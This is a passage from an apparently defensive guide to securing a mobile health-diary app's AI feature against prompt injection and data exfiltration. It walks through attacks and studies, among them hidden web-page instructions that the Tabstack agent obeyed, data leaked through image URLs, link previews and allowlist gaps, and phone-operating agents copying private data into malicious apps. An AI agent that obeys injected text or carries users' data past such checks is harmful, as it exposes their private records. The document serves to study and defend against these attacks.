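Error messages can easily undo this separation. If a request fails and the tool returns the full details to the model, those details may include the token. The app should return a short, fixed message instead.

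### Four attackers compared

The table compares these defences against four attackers. The person with a copy from a rooted phone is assumed to have taken the app's files while the phone was unlocked. "No help" means that the defence adds no protection against that attacker, even if it works properly.

| Defence | Thief with a locked phone | Another app without special rights | Copy from a rooted, unlocked phone | Sender of hostile text |
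|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No help if the thief can read the storage directly | Blocks access to private files | No help | No help |
| Android's file-based encryption or Apple's default class | Strong before the first unlock after a restart, weaker afterwards | No help beyond the sandbox | No help: the phone decrypts the files as they are copied | No help |
| Apple's Complete Protection | Strong soon after the phone locks | No help beyond the sandbox | No help | No help |
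| Whole-database encryption with a hardware-protected key | Strong if the key needs an unlocked phone and the app has closed the database | Protects the contents if the sandbox fails | Protects the copied file, unless the attacker also gets the key from memory | No help |
| Encrypted fields that the AI feature can decrypt | Protects those fields if their key is closed | Protects those fields if the sandbox fails | Protects those fields, unless the attacker can use the key | No help |
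| Separate store whose key the AI feature cannot use | Protects that store if its key is closed | Protects that store if the sandbox fails | Protects that store, unless the attacker can use the key | Protects that store |
| User-presence key | Strong while closed | Protects the data if the sandbox fails | Strong while closed, if no decrypted copies exist | Strong while closed, no help once the owner opens it for the AI feature |
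| Secret kept out of every prompt | No help | No help | No help | The model can't reveal the secret, but tools may still use it |

An app's encryption can protect data very well from people who steal the phone or copy its files, but not at all from hostile text that the AI model reads. When a developer says that an app's data is encrypted, a reviewer should ask which functions can decrypt it and whether the model can trigger any of them.

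File and database encryption won't stop someone who borrows an unlocked phone, because the phone and the app have already decrypted the data. A key that requires a user-presence check will stop them, unless they know a passcode that the key accepts or have a fingerprint registered on the phone. On a shared family tablet, several people may be able to pass the check.

### Encrypting the diary

For the health diary, the developer could encrypt the main database with SQLCipher and protect its key with the phone's hardware. On iPhones, the database would also use Complete Protection. The private entries would go in a second file, encrypted with a key that requires the user to authenticate each time it is used. The AI feature would have no tool that opens this file, and the search index would cover only ordinary entries.

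If the model can write its own queries and a letter contains hostile text, an attacker could reach all 5,000 entries when the phone's built-in encryption is the only protection. Encrypting the whole database does not reduce that number, because the app opens the database for the AI feature. Encrypting the 200 private entries with a user-presence key limits the attacker to the other 4,800 while that key is locked.

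If the developer lets the owner open private entries for the AI feature, one fingerprint touch during an attack could raise the number of exposed entries again. That number would return to 5,000 if the touch releases the key to the whole private file, but rise only to 4,801 if each touch opens a single entry.

Encryption can't protect the remaining 4,800 entries from the AI feature without also preventing it from answering questions about them. The narrow search tool has to protect them instead, by limiting each session to 30 entries.

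## Stopping stolen data from leaving the app

The narrow search tool limits how much of the diary a thief can take. To receive any of it, the thief also needs a channel that carries the data from the model to them. The developer can close most of these channels with fixed rules in the app's code, which work even when the model has followed malicious instructions.

### Ways out of the health diary

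The table covers a later version of the diary whose AI feature can also search the web, send messages and create files.

| Way out | How data travels | Rule that closes it | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply on screen | Someone holding the phone reads or photographs it | None here: the app has to limit what the feature reads | Nothing |
| Images in replies | In the address of an image that the app loads | Load no remote images | Web pictures in replies |
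| Links and previews | In the link's address, when the owner taps it or a messaging app fetches a preview | Show addresses as plain text and turn previews off | Links that open with one tap |
| Web requests and forms | In the address or the form's fields | Remove web tools while private data is in the prompt | Web lookups in conversations about the diary |
| Messages sent by tools | In the text, an attachment or an extra recipient | Let only the owner choose the recipient and press send | Automatic sending |
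| Shared files | In a file or download link that others can open | Save files in the app's private folder until the owner exports them | Automatic sharing |
| Remembered text | In a saved fact that enters a later prompt | Treat remembered facts as private data | Web lookups that use those facts |

These rules don't stop a reply from persuading the owner to pass data on, as in SafeBreach's demonstration with a fake message from a manager.

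### Images, links and previews

When a phone requests a web address, the site receives the whole address and usually records it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers use this by planting hostile text that makes the model write the address of the attacker's site with private data added to the end. If the app loads that address to display an image, the attacker receives the data without the owner tapping anything.

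An app that displays replies as plain text does not load images. For apps that display replies in a web view, Google advises converting the characters that mark HTML code so that the phone shows them as ordinary text.

The rule has to cover every screen where the model's text can appear. In a May 2026 case that Willison collected, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the program that displayed those emails loaded outside images. An attacker could use those images to obtain download links that opened the user's stored files without a login. In the diary, the same text might appear in a reply, the chat history and an exported report.

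Messaging apps can also leak data through link previews, which fetch a linked page to show its title and picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to through messaging apps, was exposed to this by default on Telegram. The preview sent the data as soon as the agent replied. OpenClaw has a setting that turns previews off, and Willison (2024) notes that software posting to Slack can turn them off for each message.

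### Lists of permitted addresses

If a feature needs the internet, the app can restrict it to a list of approved addresses. This only works if nobody can use a listed address to collect or forward data. Superhuman's list failed because it included a Google address where anyone could set up a form. Other lists have failed for different reasons:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own service. The security company PromptArmor showed that hostile text could make it upload the user's files there under the attacker's account.
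- Salesforce's list still contained a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.
- Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a flaw in Claude Code, a programming tool, which checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer name that began the same way. Anthropic has fixed this.
- OpenAI warns that a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, so a check on the first address isn't enough.

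The diary's developer could allow the app to contact only the developer's own server, check the full host name of each request and refuse redirects. The server should also accept data only into the logged-in owner's account. Otherwise, an attacker could send the data to their own account on that server, as in the Claude Cowork theft.

### A sound rule with a gap

Anthropic's web fetch tool lets Claude open a web page only if the user typed its exact address or the address came from certain other sources, such as search results. The software around the model refuses any address that Claude composed itself, without relying on a list of sites. This blocks the usual attack, in which the model adds private data to an attacker's address.

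Willison (2026) admired the design but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it. The tool also accepted links on pages that it had already fetched. An attacker could therefore set up a site with a series of links and learn information from which ones Claude chose, even though Claude had composed none of the addresses. Paul's test extracted the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

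The rule controlled who wrote each address, but the choice of address can also leak data. Choosing one of 26 links, for example, can reveal one letter. Limiting the number of requests limits this loss, since five such choices reveal at most five letters. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, describes both a request limit and a list of permitted domains. It also lists previously fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses, so developers should check whether Paul's gap remains in the version they use.

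OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT has a similar limit. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. Otherwise it tries another site or warns the user. An address made up for one victim will normally fail this check. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that which known public addresses ChatGPT loads could still leak a little data. It suggests refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, and adds that some OpenAI developers may not know about the rule and may leave it out of new features.

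### The Tabstack case

An AI agent that can submit web forms can send out a whole conversation at once. In May 2026, Brave tested Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for AI agents, by asking it to summarise a page that Brave controlled. The page contained instructions that human visitors could not see. The agent followed them instead of summarising the page. It opened an outside form, filled in the user's request and the conversation so far, and submitted it to Brave's server without asking for confirmation. In its reasoning log, the agent described the hidden instructions as part of the task. Tabstack had an optional setting for written restrictions on the agent, but it was off by default.

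Mozilla confirmed the flaw the day after Brave reported it and released a fix on 1 June, which Brave verified. According to Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents*, the engineers assumed that hostile text would sometimes control the model, and put a check between the model's decisions and the browser. The check looks at the type of each form field, where the value came from and whether a person approved it:

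- The agent can fill in controls such as search boxes and date pickers, but it can submit them only to the host of the current page.
- It can't fill in free-text or sensitive fields automatically, or submit a form containing values it entered without approval.
- Customers can list trusted hosts where these limits don't apply. The list must include both the page and the form's destination.
- An address that the customer supplies as a starting point counts as permission to interact with that site. An address that the agent finds does not.

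When the check blocks an action in automatic mode, Tabstack tells the user how to proceed but keeps that message out of the prompt. Hostile text therefore can't use the message to make the agent persuade the user to turn off the check.

The same-host rule gives little protection if the agent is already on the attacker's site, because anything it types into a search box there would go to the attacker. Mozilla describes no similar limit on the addresses the agent can open, although an address can also carry data. A developer who copies this fix should add such a limit.

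### Removing the network

The strictest rule takes away network tools whenever private data is in the prompt. ChatGPT has an optional setting like this called Lockdown Mode. In February 2026 it was available only to enterprise customers, according to Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), but some personal accounts now have it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says users who turn it on lose live browsing, pictures from the web, file downloads, in-depth research and agent mode. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages. Hostile text in those pages or in an uploaded file can make an answer wrong, and OpenAI warns that connected apps may still leak data.

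The diary app could apply such a rule automatically. Once its code adds a diary entry to a prompt, it would remove the web tool for the rest of the conversation. The owner could look up a migraine drug online and then ask about the diary, but would need to start a new conversation to search the web again.

Saved facts could undo this protection. If the app saves "takes medication for migraine" and adds it to a later conversation, the web tool will be available there. The app should treat the saved fact like a diary entry and remove the web tool when it loads the fact. It should load such facts only for questions about the diary, because if it loaded them in every conversation, the owner could never use the web tool.

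Hostile text can also plant false facts. In Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, such text made Claude save false memories in five of ten tests, although in all ten the model either noticed a possible attack or questioned whether it should save the information. The diary should therefore not save facts from conversations that contain imported text.

### Instructions, markers and filters

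Mozilla also wrapped text from web pages in tags and added a warning to each block. It calls this protection structural because its software always adds the tags, but the model can still ignore them.

Google similarly advises Android developers to put outside text between markers, tell the model to ignore any commands between them, and alter any copies of the markers that appear in the text. This is easy to do and may help. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed instructions in hostile web pages less often when the input kept the page's structure.

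Written restrictions have performed much less well in tests. They failed to protect the database in Pedro and colleagues' tests, and in *Who Asked for My Data?*, restrictions in the system prompt reduced theft by phone-operating agents only from 94.22% to 93.49%. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared several defences on an agent that held a secret token and read a web page written by an attacker. The token was fake, and the agent's tools sent nothing.

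| Defence | What it relies on | Share of attacks that leaked the token |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted destinations | Code | 0% |
| The model that reads the page never receives the token | Code | 0% |
| Written ban on revealing the token "in any form" | Model's judgement | 0% |
| Written ban on specific behaviours, without that phrase | Model's judgement | 48.8% |
| Outside text in a separate channel of the prompt | Model's judgement | 38.8% |
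| SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions | Model's judgement | 32.5% |

With an ordinary confidentiality instruction, GPT-4o leaked the token in 32% of attacks in one run and 40% in another, so the separate channel made no clear difference. The broad ban worked as well as the two defences in code, but removing one phrase from it raised the leaks from none to almost half. Developers can't reliably predict which wording will prevent leaks. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones may do better, but the list of destinations would work equally well with any model.

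Filters look for attacks in the text going into the model or for secrets in the text coming out. They can stop known attacks, as Google's did with SafeBreach's notifications. But many filters are also models that hostile text can fool. Rahman and Kim also tested a filter that searched outgoing text for the token, and it missed the token every time the attacker disguised it in a form the filter did not cover.

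Checking the format of the output is more reliable, because ordinary code can do it. If the feature finds the appointment date in a letter, the app can reject anything except a single date in the coming year. Hostile text in the letter might cause a wrong date, but a diary entry could not fit in the answer.

### Keeping untrusted text away from private data

Developers can also design the feature so that hostile text cannot steer a model that has both private data and a way to send it out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs, and the table shows how each applies to the diary.

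| Design | How it works in the diary | What hostile text can still do | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as showing a chart, and never receives the results | Affect the choice of action, if the owner pastes it into the request | Written answers based on the diary |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading a letter | Change the text of a message already in the plan | Actions that depend on what the letter contains |
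| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each letter and returns only a date or a yes or no | Falsify the result for its own letter | Free-form comparisons of letters |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads the letters and has no tools | Falsify the text that the second model returns | Little, for simple tasks |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and the app runs it on the letter | Falsify data that the program handles | Tasks whose steps the model can't foresee |
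| Context minimisation | The app turns the question into a search, then removes the question before the model writes an answer | Affect the search, or the answer if a search result contains it | Details of the question that the search leaves out |

A fixed plan doesn't control what a message contains. For example, an owner might ask an assistant to answer an attacker's email using information from recent mail. The plan correctly includes a reply to the attacker, but hostile text in the email can still make the model put private information in that reply. Preventing this requires limits on data as well as actions.

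#### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds such a limit to the dual LLM and code-then-execute designs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. If the diary's owner asked it to find the appointment date in a letter and send it to a sister, the steps would be:

1. A privileged model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program that extracts the date and sends it to the sister.
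2. The app runs the program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns the date.
3. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, such as a rule that text from private entries may go only to the owner's doctor.

Hostile text in the letter can produce a wrong date, but it can't add a second recipient, because the model that writes the program never reads the letter.

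Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Without CaMeL, the success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

In every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent had copied outside text into its instructions to another. A new version, multi-CaMeL, sends outside text through a separate channel that the second agent's planning model can't read, and no attack succeeded against it. The same problem could arise in an app that turns the output of a model on the phone into instructions for a larger model on a server.

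CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a set of workplace tasks, it lowered the share agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers had turned off the policy checks in step 3, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

The policy checks reduce CaMeL's usefulness more. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that they halve it on a set of banking tasks. The paper also identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL marks data as secret when a secret affects a step that runs, but a skipped step can also reveal the secret.

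Their alternative is a small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a label showing whether it is secret or untrusted. Computer-checked proofs show that secret values can't influence public ones unless the developer deliberately changes a label, though a secret can still affect whether the program finishes. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded.

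These systems would be hard to run on a phone. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, partly because the model has to write a whole program. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, weaker models generally lost more usefulness, so a phone-sized model would probably lose a lot.

The diary's developer can get much of CaMeL's benefit more simply by keeping a fixed button for each task, so that imported letters and diary entries never share a prompt. This is less flexible, but an app with two or three tasks doesn't need a model to plan them.

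### Asking the owner to confirm

Google advises developers to ask the user before an AI feature does anything risky, such as sending a message. This helps only if the user can recognise a bad request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers were asked to approve or refuse an agent's actions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four dialogs, and half of the requests were unsafe.

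| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

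Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two dialogs may be due to chance. Even with the best dialog, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Users of a real app would probably do worse, because they might see only one attack in several years and have less reason to be suspicious.

A useful dialog has to show the data, the recipient and the reason for the request. Suppose the diary's owner asks the AI feature to send a clinic the dates of recent headaches but no notes. Hostile text makes the feature attach a file of full entries. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the dialog should state that the file contains the full text of 12 entries. It should also show the clinic's complete address and quote the owner's original request, including the words "no notes", so that the owner can spot the conflict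 without remembering the request.

As with the fingerprint prompt, the app's own code must write this dialog. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example in which an agent adds a second recipient to an email and leaves it out of the description. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description but refused when shown a card that trusted code had produced from the actual email.

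In a larger test with a simulated approver, such cards cut the success rate of false descriptions from 54% to 3%. Neither test involved people. The app also has to carry out exactly what the owner approved. Kodathala and colleagues checked eight agent systems and found that in four of them the action could change after approval.

Even a well-written dialog protects less when users approve requests out of habit. Kodathala and colleagues' simulated human still gave in to a flood of requests 45% to 60% of the time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user approval played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

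Narrower permissions can reduce the number of prompts. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that choosing "Always Allow" for an email tool permits every future recipient and attachment. Their system, ConLeash, lets the user allow particular files to go to particular people, and prompts again only when a request goes beyond that. In a 16-person study, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with the usual dialog.

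The diary could avoid most confirmation dialogs by giving the model no tool for sending. The model would write a draft, and the owner would read it, choose a recipient and send it from an ordinary screen. The app should remove any invisible characters before showing the whole draft, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in such characters.

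## When an AI assistant operates other apps

A phone-operating agent uses apps through the screen, as a person would. It can take an entry out of the diary even if the developer has removed every tool that would let the diary's own AI feature send one out. Because the agent is not part of the diary, it can bypass most of the limits the developer built into that feature.

### How an agent carries data between apps

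Suppose someone who keeps a diary on their phone asks an AI agent to check on a refund in a shopping app. The shopping app is malicious, and its refund page requires proof of a medical reason. The agent opens the diary, reads an entry about migraines, and types the entry into a form in the shopping app.

The sandbox worked correctly, because the shopping app never tried to open the diary's files. The diary app decrypted the entry and displayed it, as it would for the phone's owner. The agent had the owner's permission to read the screen, and it copied the entry from there. It acted as a confused deputy with the owner's access to almost every app on the phone.

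An agent that works through the screen can take only what an app displays, with two exceptions. An app's sharing function may export more than the screen showed. The agent can also grant another app permission to read data managed by the phone, such as contacts or photos. Ordinary permissions don't open another app's private folder, so the agent still can't get records that an app never shows or shares.

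| Diary data | Can the agent take it? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary entries | Yes, by reading the screen or using a Share button |
| Private entries | Only after the owner passes the fingerprint check |
| Chat history | Yes, by scrolling through it |
| Exported PDF in shared storage | Yes, by opening it, sharing it or granting another app access to files |
| Login token | No, because no screen shows it |
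| Deleted entries in the write-ahead log | No, because no screen shows them |

An agent with enough time could scroll through all 4,800 ordinary entries. It could also type questions into the diary's AI feature, as someone who borrowed the phone might. The limit of 60 entries a day would apply only to those questions.

### Three patterns of theft

*Who Asked for My Data?*, published in November 2026, reports on 14,650 attempts at this kind of theft. The researchers assumed that the user had installed a malicious app and asked an agent to do something ordinary in it, such as checking the status of a request. The app would not show the result until the agent supplied data from elsewhere on the phone. The attacker controlled only the malicious app, not the agent, the operating system or the app that held the data.

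The study identifies three ways for the data to reach the malicious app:

| Pattern | What the agent does | What the malicious app gets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping | Reads data in one app and types it into the malicious one | Only what the agent saw | 95.09% |
| Sharing | Uses a Share button or copy and paste | Everything in the shared item, including parts the agent never read | 93.79% |
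| Permission | Approves the malicious app's request for access | Direct access to whatever the permission covers, possibly long after the task ends | 94.51% |

The researchers tested nine agents on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS, using five language models to choose the agents' actions. Their 83 scenarios covered 11 kinds of data, including contacts, photos, location, health records and data in apps' private storage. They ran each scenario five times with every model and every agent that worked on the scenario's platform. A run ended after 30 actions or ten minutes. The researchers first stored data with known values, and they counted a theft only if that data arrived in the malicious app.

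The thefts succeeded in 13,835 of the 14,650 trials, or 94.44%. The success rate was 94.01% on Android, 94.43% on iOS and 96.00% on HarmonyOS. On each platform, the rates for different agents differed by less than three percentage points. The rate varied more between models, from 81.77% with Gemini 3.7 Flash to 98.91% with DeepSeek V4.

The trials on private storage are the most relevant to the health diary. The researchers built apps that kept their data in private files and displayed it on ordinary screens. Retyping succeeded in 466 of 500 trials (93.2%) and sharing in 450 of 500 (90%). The permission pattern doesn't apply here because there is no permission for the malicious app to request.

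The researchers also demonstrated each pattern with a well-known app. In the first demonstration, an agent copied the details of a payment from Alipay, including the merchant and the amount. In the second, sharing one travel note from Google Keep, a note-taking app, revealed the user's travel dates and home address and a contact's phone number. In the third, the agent gave the malicious app access to the phone's contacts, and the app then read several names and numbers by itself.

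These figures do not cover the strongest models of December 2026. The other three models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL 235B. Haiku and Flash are smaller, cheaper model lines, and both Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL date from 2025. A stronger model might recognise more of the malicious requests, but it might also carry out more of the thefts that weaker models fail to complete.

Every trial began with the malicious app already on the phone, so the 94.44% also doesn't measure a typical user's chance of losing data. Keeping such apps off phones may be difficult. Four security scanners flagged none of the 83 malicious apps, which contained only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions. The agent carried out the remaining steps of the attack. The researchers did not submit the apps to any public app store, so the study doesn't show whether a store's review would have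 caught them.

#### Most failures were not refusals

The agents failed to deliver the data in 815 trials. In 458 of these (56.20%), the agent ran out of steps or got stuck repeating the same actions. It explicitly refused in 274 trials and cancelled or denied a request, such as a permission prompt, in the other 83.

Agents refused or cancelled in only 357 trials (2.4%). If developers make agents more reliable without making them better at recognising unauthorised requests, many of the 458 attempts that got stuck could succeed as thefts.

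### What the defences achieved

The researchers tried several defences that act on the model's decisions. They used one agent, Open-AutoGLM, and ran all 83 scenarios once with each of the five models. The table shows how often the theft still succeeded.

| Defence | Retyping | Sharing | Permission | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 93.33% | 94.71% | 94.22% |
| Restriction in the user's request | 76.36% | 73.33% | 14.71% | 50.12% |
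| Restriction in the system prompt | 91.82% | 94.07% | 94.12% | 93.49% |
| Both restrictions | 67.27% | 71.85% | 20.00% | 49.40% |
| Automatic check that each action fits the user's task | 94.55% | 93.33% | 44.12% | 73.49% |
| Automatic check on permissions and data transfers | 80.00% | 81.48% | 44.12% | 65.78% |

The experiment can't show whether a restriction works better in the user's request than in the system prompt, because the two restrictions also had different wording. The one in the request prohibited specific actions: granting new permissions and getting personal data from other apps. The one in the system prompt explained general principles and told the agent to use only the data that the task required. A malicious app can appear to satisfy that rule by presenting the data as necessary for the task.

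The specific restriction worked best against the permission pattern, probably because a permission dialog is easy to recognise as something the user has prohibited, while typing text into a form or pressing Share looks like normal work. The automatic check on whether actions fit the task had the same weakness and stopped no thefts that relied on retyping or sharing.

The restriction's effect also varied by model. It reduced the success rate from 77.11% to 18.07% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only from 97.59% to 60.24% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding the system prompt's restriction raised Haiku's rate to 72.29%. With 83 trials per model, some of that increase may be chance, but the result gives developers no reason to assume that adding more safety instructions makes an assistant safer.

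A blanket ban on agents using personal data from other apps would prevent the theft, but it would also stop them from doing tasks that users request, such as copying a flight time from an email into a calendar.

#### Hiding the screen from the agent

The app that holds the data can also try to keep the agent from seeing it. The researchers tested this on the apps they had built, using all nine agents with GPT-5.6 Luna. Blocking screen capture reduced the success rate of retyping and sharing from 98.50% to 54.00%, but this average combines three very different results:

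| Platform | Without protection | With screen capture blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 100% (90 of 90) | 44.44% (40 of 90) |
| iOS | 97.14% (68 of 70) | 97.14% (68 of 70) |
| HarmonyOS | 97.50% (39 of 40) | 0% (0 of 40) |

On iOS, screen-capture protection reacts when something records or mirrors the screen but generally doesn't prevent screenshots. An agent that works from screenshots can therefore keep working.

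Agents may not need a screenshot to read an app. Android and iOS can also describe the text and buttons on a screen to other software, mainly so that screen readers can speak them aloud for blind users, and agents can use this description too. Each of the nine agents made ten attempts on Android, so the 40 remaining successes could mean that four agents read the protected screens another way every time and the other five were completely blocked.

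Restricting the description made no difference on any platform, either alone or when added to the screenshot protection. On Android, the restriction hides the content from only some services, and hiding it from all of them would also shut out screen readers. The researchers point out that if a developer closed every route, agents could no longer help the user with legitimate tasks that need the data.

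### Two studies with lower success rates

*Measuring the Security of Mobile LLM Agents under Adversarial Prompts* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents against eight attacks, with ten trials of each combination. The hostile text arrived in adverts, web pages, emails and messages. The simplest attacks, such as getting an agent to tap an advert or enter details on a fake login page, succeeded in an average of 6.38 trials out of 10. The three attacks that required the agent to collect data in one app and send it from another succeeded in an average of 1.04.

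That low average comes entirely from one agent. Mobile-Agent-E completed each of the three cross-app thefts in 7 to 9 of 10 trials, and the other seven agents never completed one. Some of those seven tried and failed. For example, M3A tried to steal a contact's phone number in eight trials but never delivered it. Three other agents couldn't use several apps even for ordinary tasks, because their designers built them to work in one app at a time.

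Du and colleagues ran a harmless version of every task to check whether agents that didn't carry out an attack had resisted it or were simply unable to do the task. Mobile-Agent-E completed all the harmless tasks and was also the easiest to exploit. It installed malware in 9 out of 10 trials, even though the phone displayed warnings. Those warnings are meant for a person to read, but an agent can tap the same buttons a person would.

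*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed hostile text in the ordinary content of 13 real Android apps, including emails, social media posts, calendar events and files, and in the output of outside tools. The attacker didn't need to install anything on the phone. Six agents each attempted 142 tasks, and the attacks' success rate ranged from 40.4% of runs for MAI-UI-8B to 66.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates include attacks with aims other than theft, such as spreading scam links and deleting data. Disclosure of sensitive information was one of the aims that succeeded consistently with most agents.

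The rates include attacks that an agent carried out only partly, but exclude runs in which the agent never reached the hostile text. MAI-UI-8B failed to reach it in 53 of the 142 tasks. Counting such runs as unsuccessful attacks would lower its rate from 40.4% to 25.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 66.9% to 61.3%. Excluding them makes sense for judging how well an agent resists an attack it encounters, because otherwise an agent could look safe just by failing to reach the text. The lower figures are better for estimating how often a given agent would cause harm today.

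Chen and colleagues also instructed the model in its system prompt to distrust content it found in apps. This reduced the attack success rate against one Qwen model from 51.6% to 37.0%. A more elaborate defence, which also scanned for hostile text and checked actions before the agent performed them, reduced it only to 35.7%. With either defence, the agent finished the user's task safely about as often as before. Most of the improvement came from runs in which the agent avoided the attack but failed to finish the task. The number of these runs rose from 2 to 20 with the instruction and to 24 with the more elaborate defence.

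The three studies placed the attacker in different positions and counted success differently, so their rates are not directly comparable:

| Study | Where the attacker's request appeared | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Adverts, web pages, emails and messages | The agent completed the whole attack | 10.4% for cross-app attacks |
| Chen and colleagues | Ordinary content in real apps, and tool output | The agent carried out all or part of the attack after reaching the text | 40.4% to 66.9% |
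| *Who Asked for My Data?* | The app in which the user had asked the agent to work | The malicious app received the data | 94.44% |

Much of the difference between the last two studies' results may come from the malicious app's ability to block the user's task until it gets the data. *Who Asked for My Data?* repeated 391 successful thefts with apps that still asked for the data but let the agent finish without it. Only 51.92% of the thefts succeeded again, within the range that Chen and colleagues found. An agent that stopped and told the user about the demand, instead of trying to satisfy it, would remove much of the malicious app's advantage.

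The user's request also affects how much attention an agent pays to a message, so an agent is most exposed to a stranger's text when the user has asked it to deal with that text. In one test by Du and colleagues, a hostile email or WhatsApp message arrived while the agent was writing a note, and the attack succeeded in only about one trial in ten. Chen and colleagues gave agents tasks that involved reading the message, and found high attack success rates for the four general-purpose models.

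### What an app's developer can do

The diary's developer usually can't tell whether a tap came from the owner or an agent, so the practical approach is to decide which screens an agent may use and make the others hard to read or share.

The developer should block screen capture on the screens that show private entries. This would help somewhat on Android but, on the evidence above, would do almost nothing to stop screenshots on an iPhone. It would also stop the owner from taking a screenshot to show a doctor, so the developer may prefer to leave ordinary entries unprotected.

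A fresh identity check, tied to a user-presence key, is a stronger barrier because an agent can't supply a fingerprint. The diary should require this check when someone opens a private entry, not just when the app starts. Otherwise, an owner who unlocks the diary in the morning could leave everything open to an agent in the afternoon. Even with this check, an agent can read an entry once it is on screen, so the diary should close the entry as soon as the owner leaves that screen. *Who Asked for My Data?* did not test identity checks, so there is no measured success rate for this defence.

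The developer can also reduce what each screen reveals. The diary's main list could show only the date of each entry, so that an agent looking for the reminder settings would not also read a week of symptoms. The app should never display the login token, even on a hidden debugging page.

Sharing needs its own limits, because one tap can send far more than the screen shows. The diary could leave the Share button off private entries and let the owner share only one ordinary entry at a time. Before exporting a longer report, it could list the contents and ask for the owner's fingerprint, because the agent could approve a list without the owner.

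None of this prevents an agent from copying an ordinary entry that the owner is allowed to read. The developer could block agents from the whole diary, but then an owner who can't easily use a touchscreen would lose a helpful way to write in it.

### What only the platform can do

When an agent retypes a diary entry into a shopping app, the diary app can detect only that it displayed the entry, and the shopping app can detect only that it received some text. Neither developer can check whether the phone's owner agreed to the transfer. The operating system is better able to check this because it controls how agents read and operate both apps.

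*Who Asked for My Data?* proposes that a trusted part of the system record which data the user's task requires and which apps may receive it. An app could not widen those limits by demanding more. Anything beyond them would require the user's own confirmation, in a dialog the agent can't operate. The same rule would stop an agent from granting permissions on the user's behalf.

The system could also filter the screen before passing it to the agent. For example, it could hide the text of diary entries from an agent that only needs the menu buttons. To work, the filter would have to cover both screenshots and screen descriptions, and an app's developer can't guarantee that it does.

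Tracking the data itself is harder because an agent can reword it. If an agent reads "migraine since Tuesday" and types "unwell this week", a search for matching text will find nothing. The researchers consider this an unsolved problem. When they tested an automatic check on data transfers, 65.78% of attempted thefts still succeeded, which suggests that a platform would need something much stricter.

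Platforms also need to give agents a safe way to exchange data with the operating system. According to *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), agents from outside companies lack dedicated interfaces for this, so they use channels meant for other purposes. Some of these channels don't verify the sender. The paper recommends secure channels for an agent's input and output, and a protected way to capture the screen.

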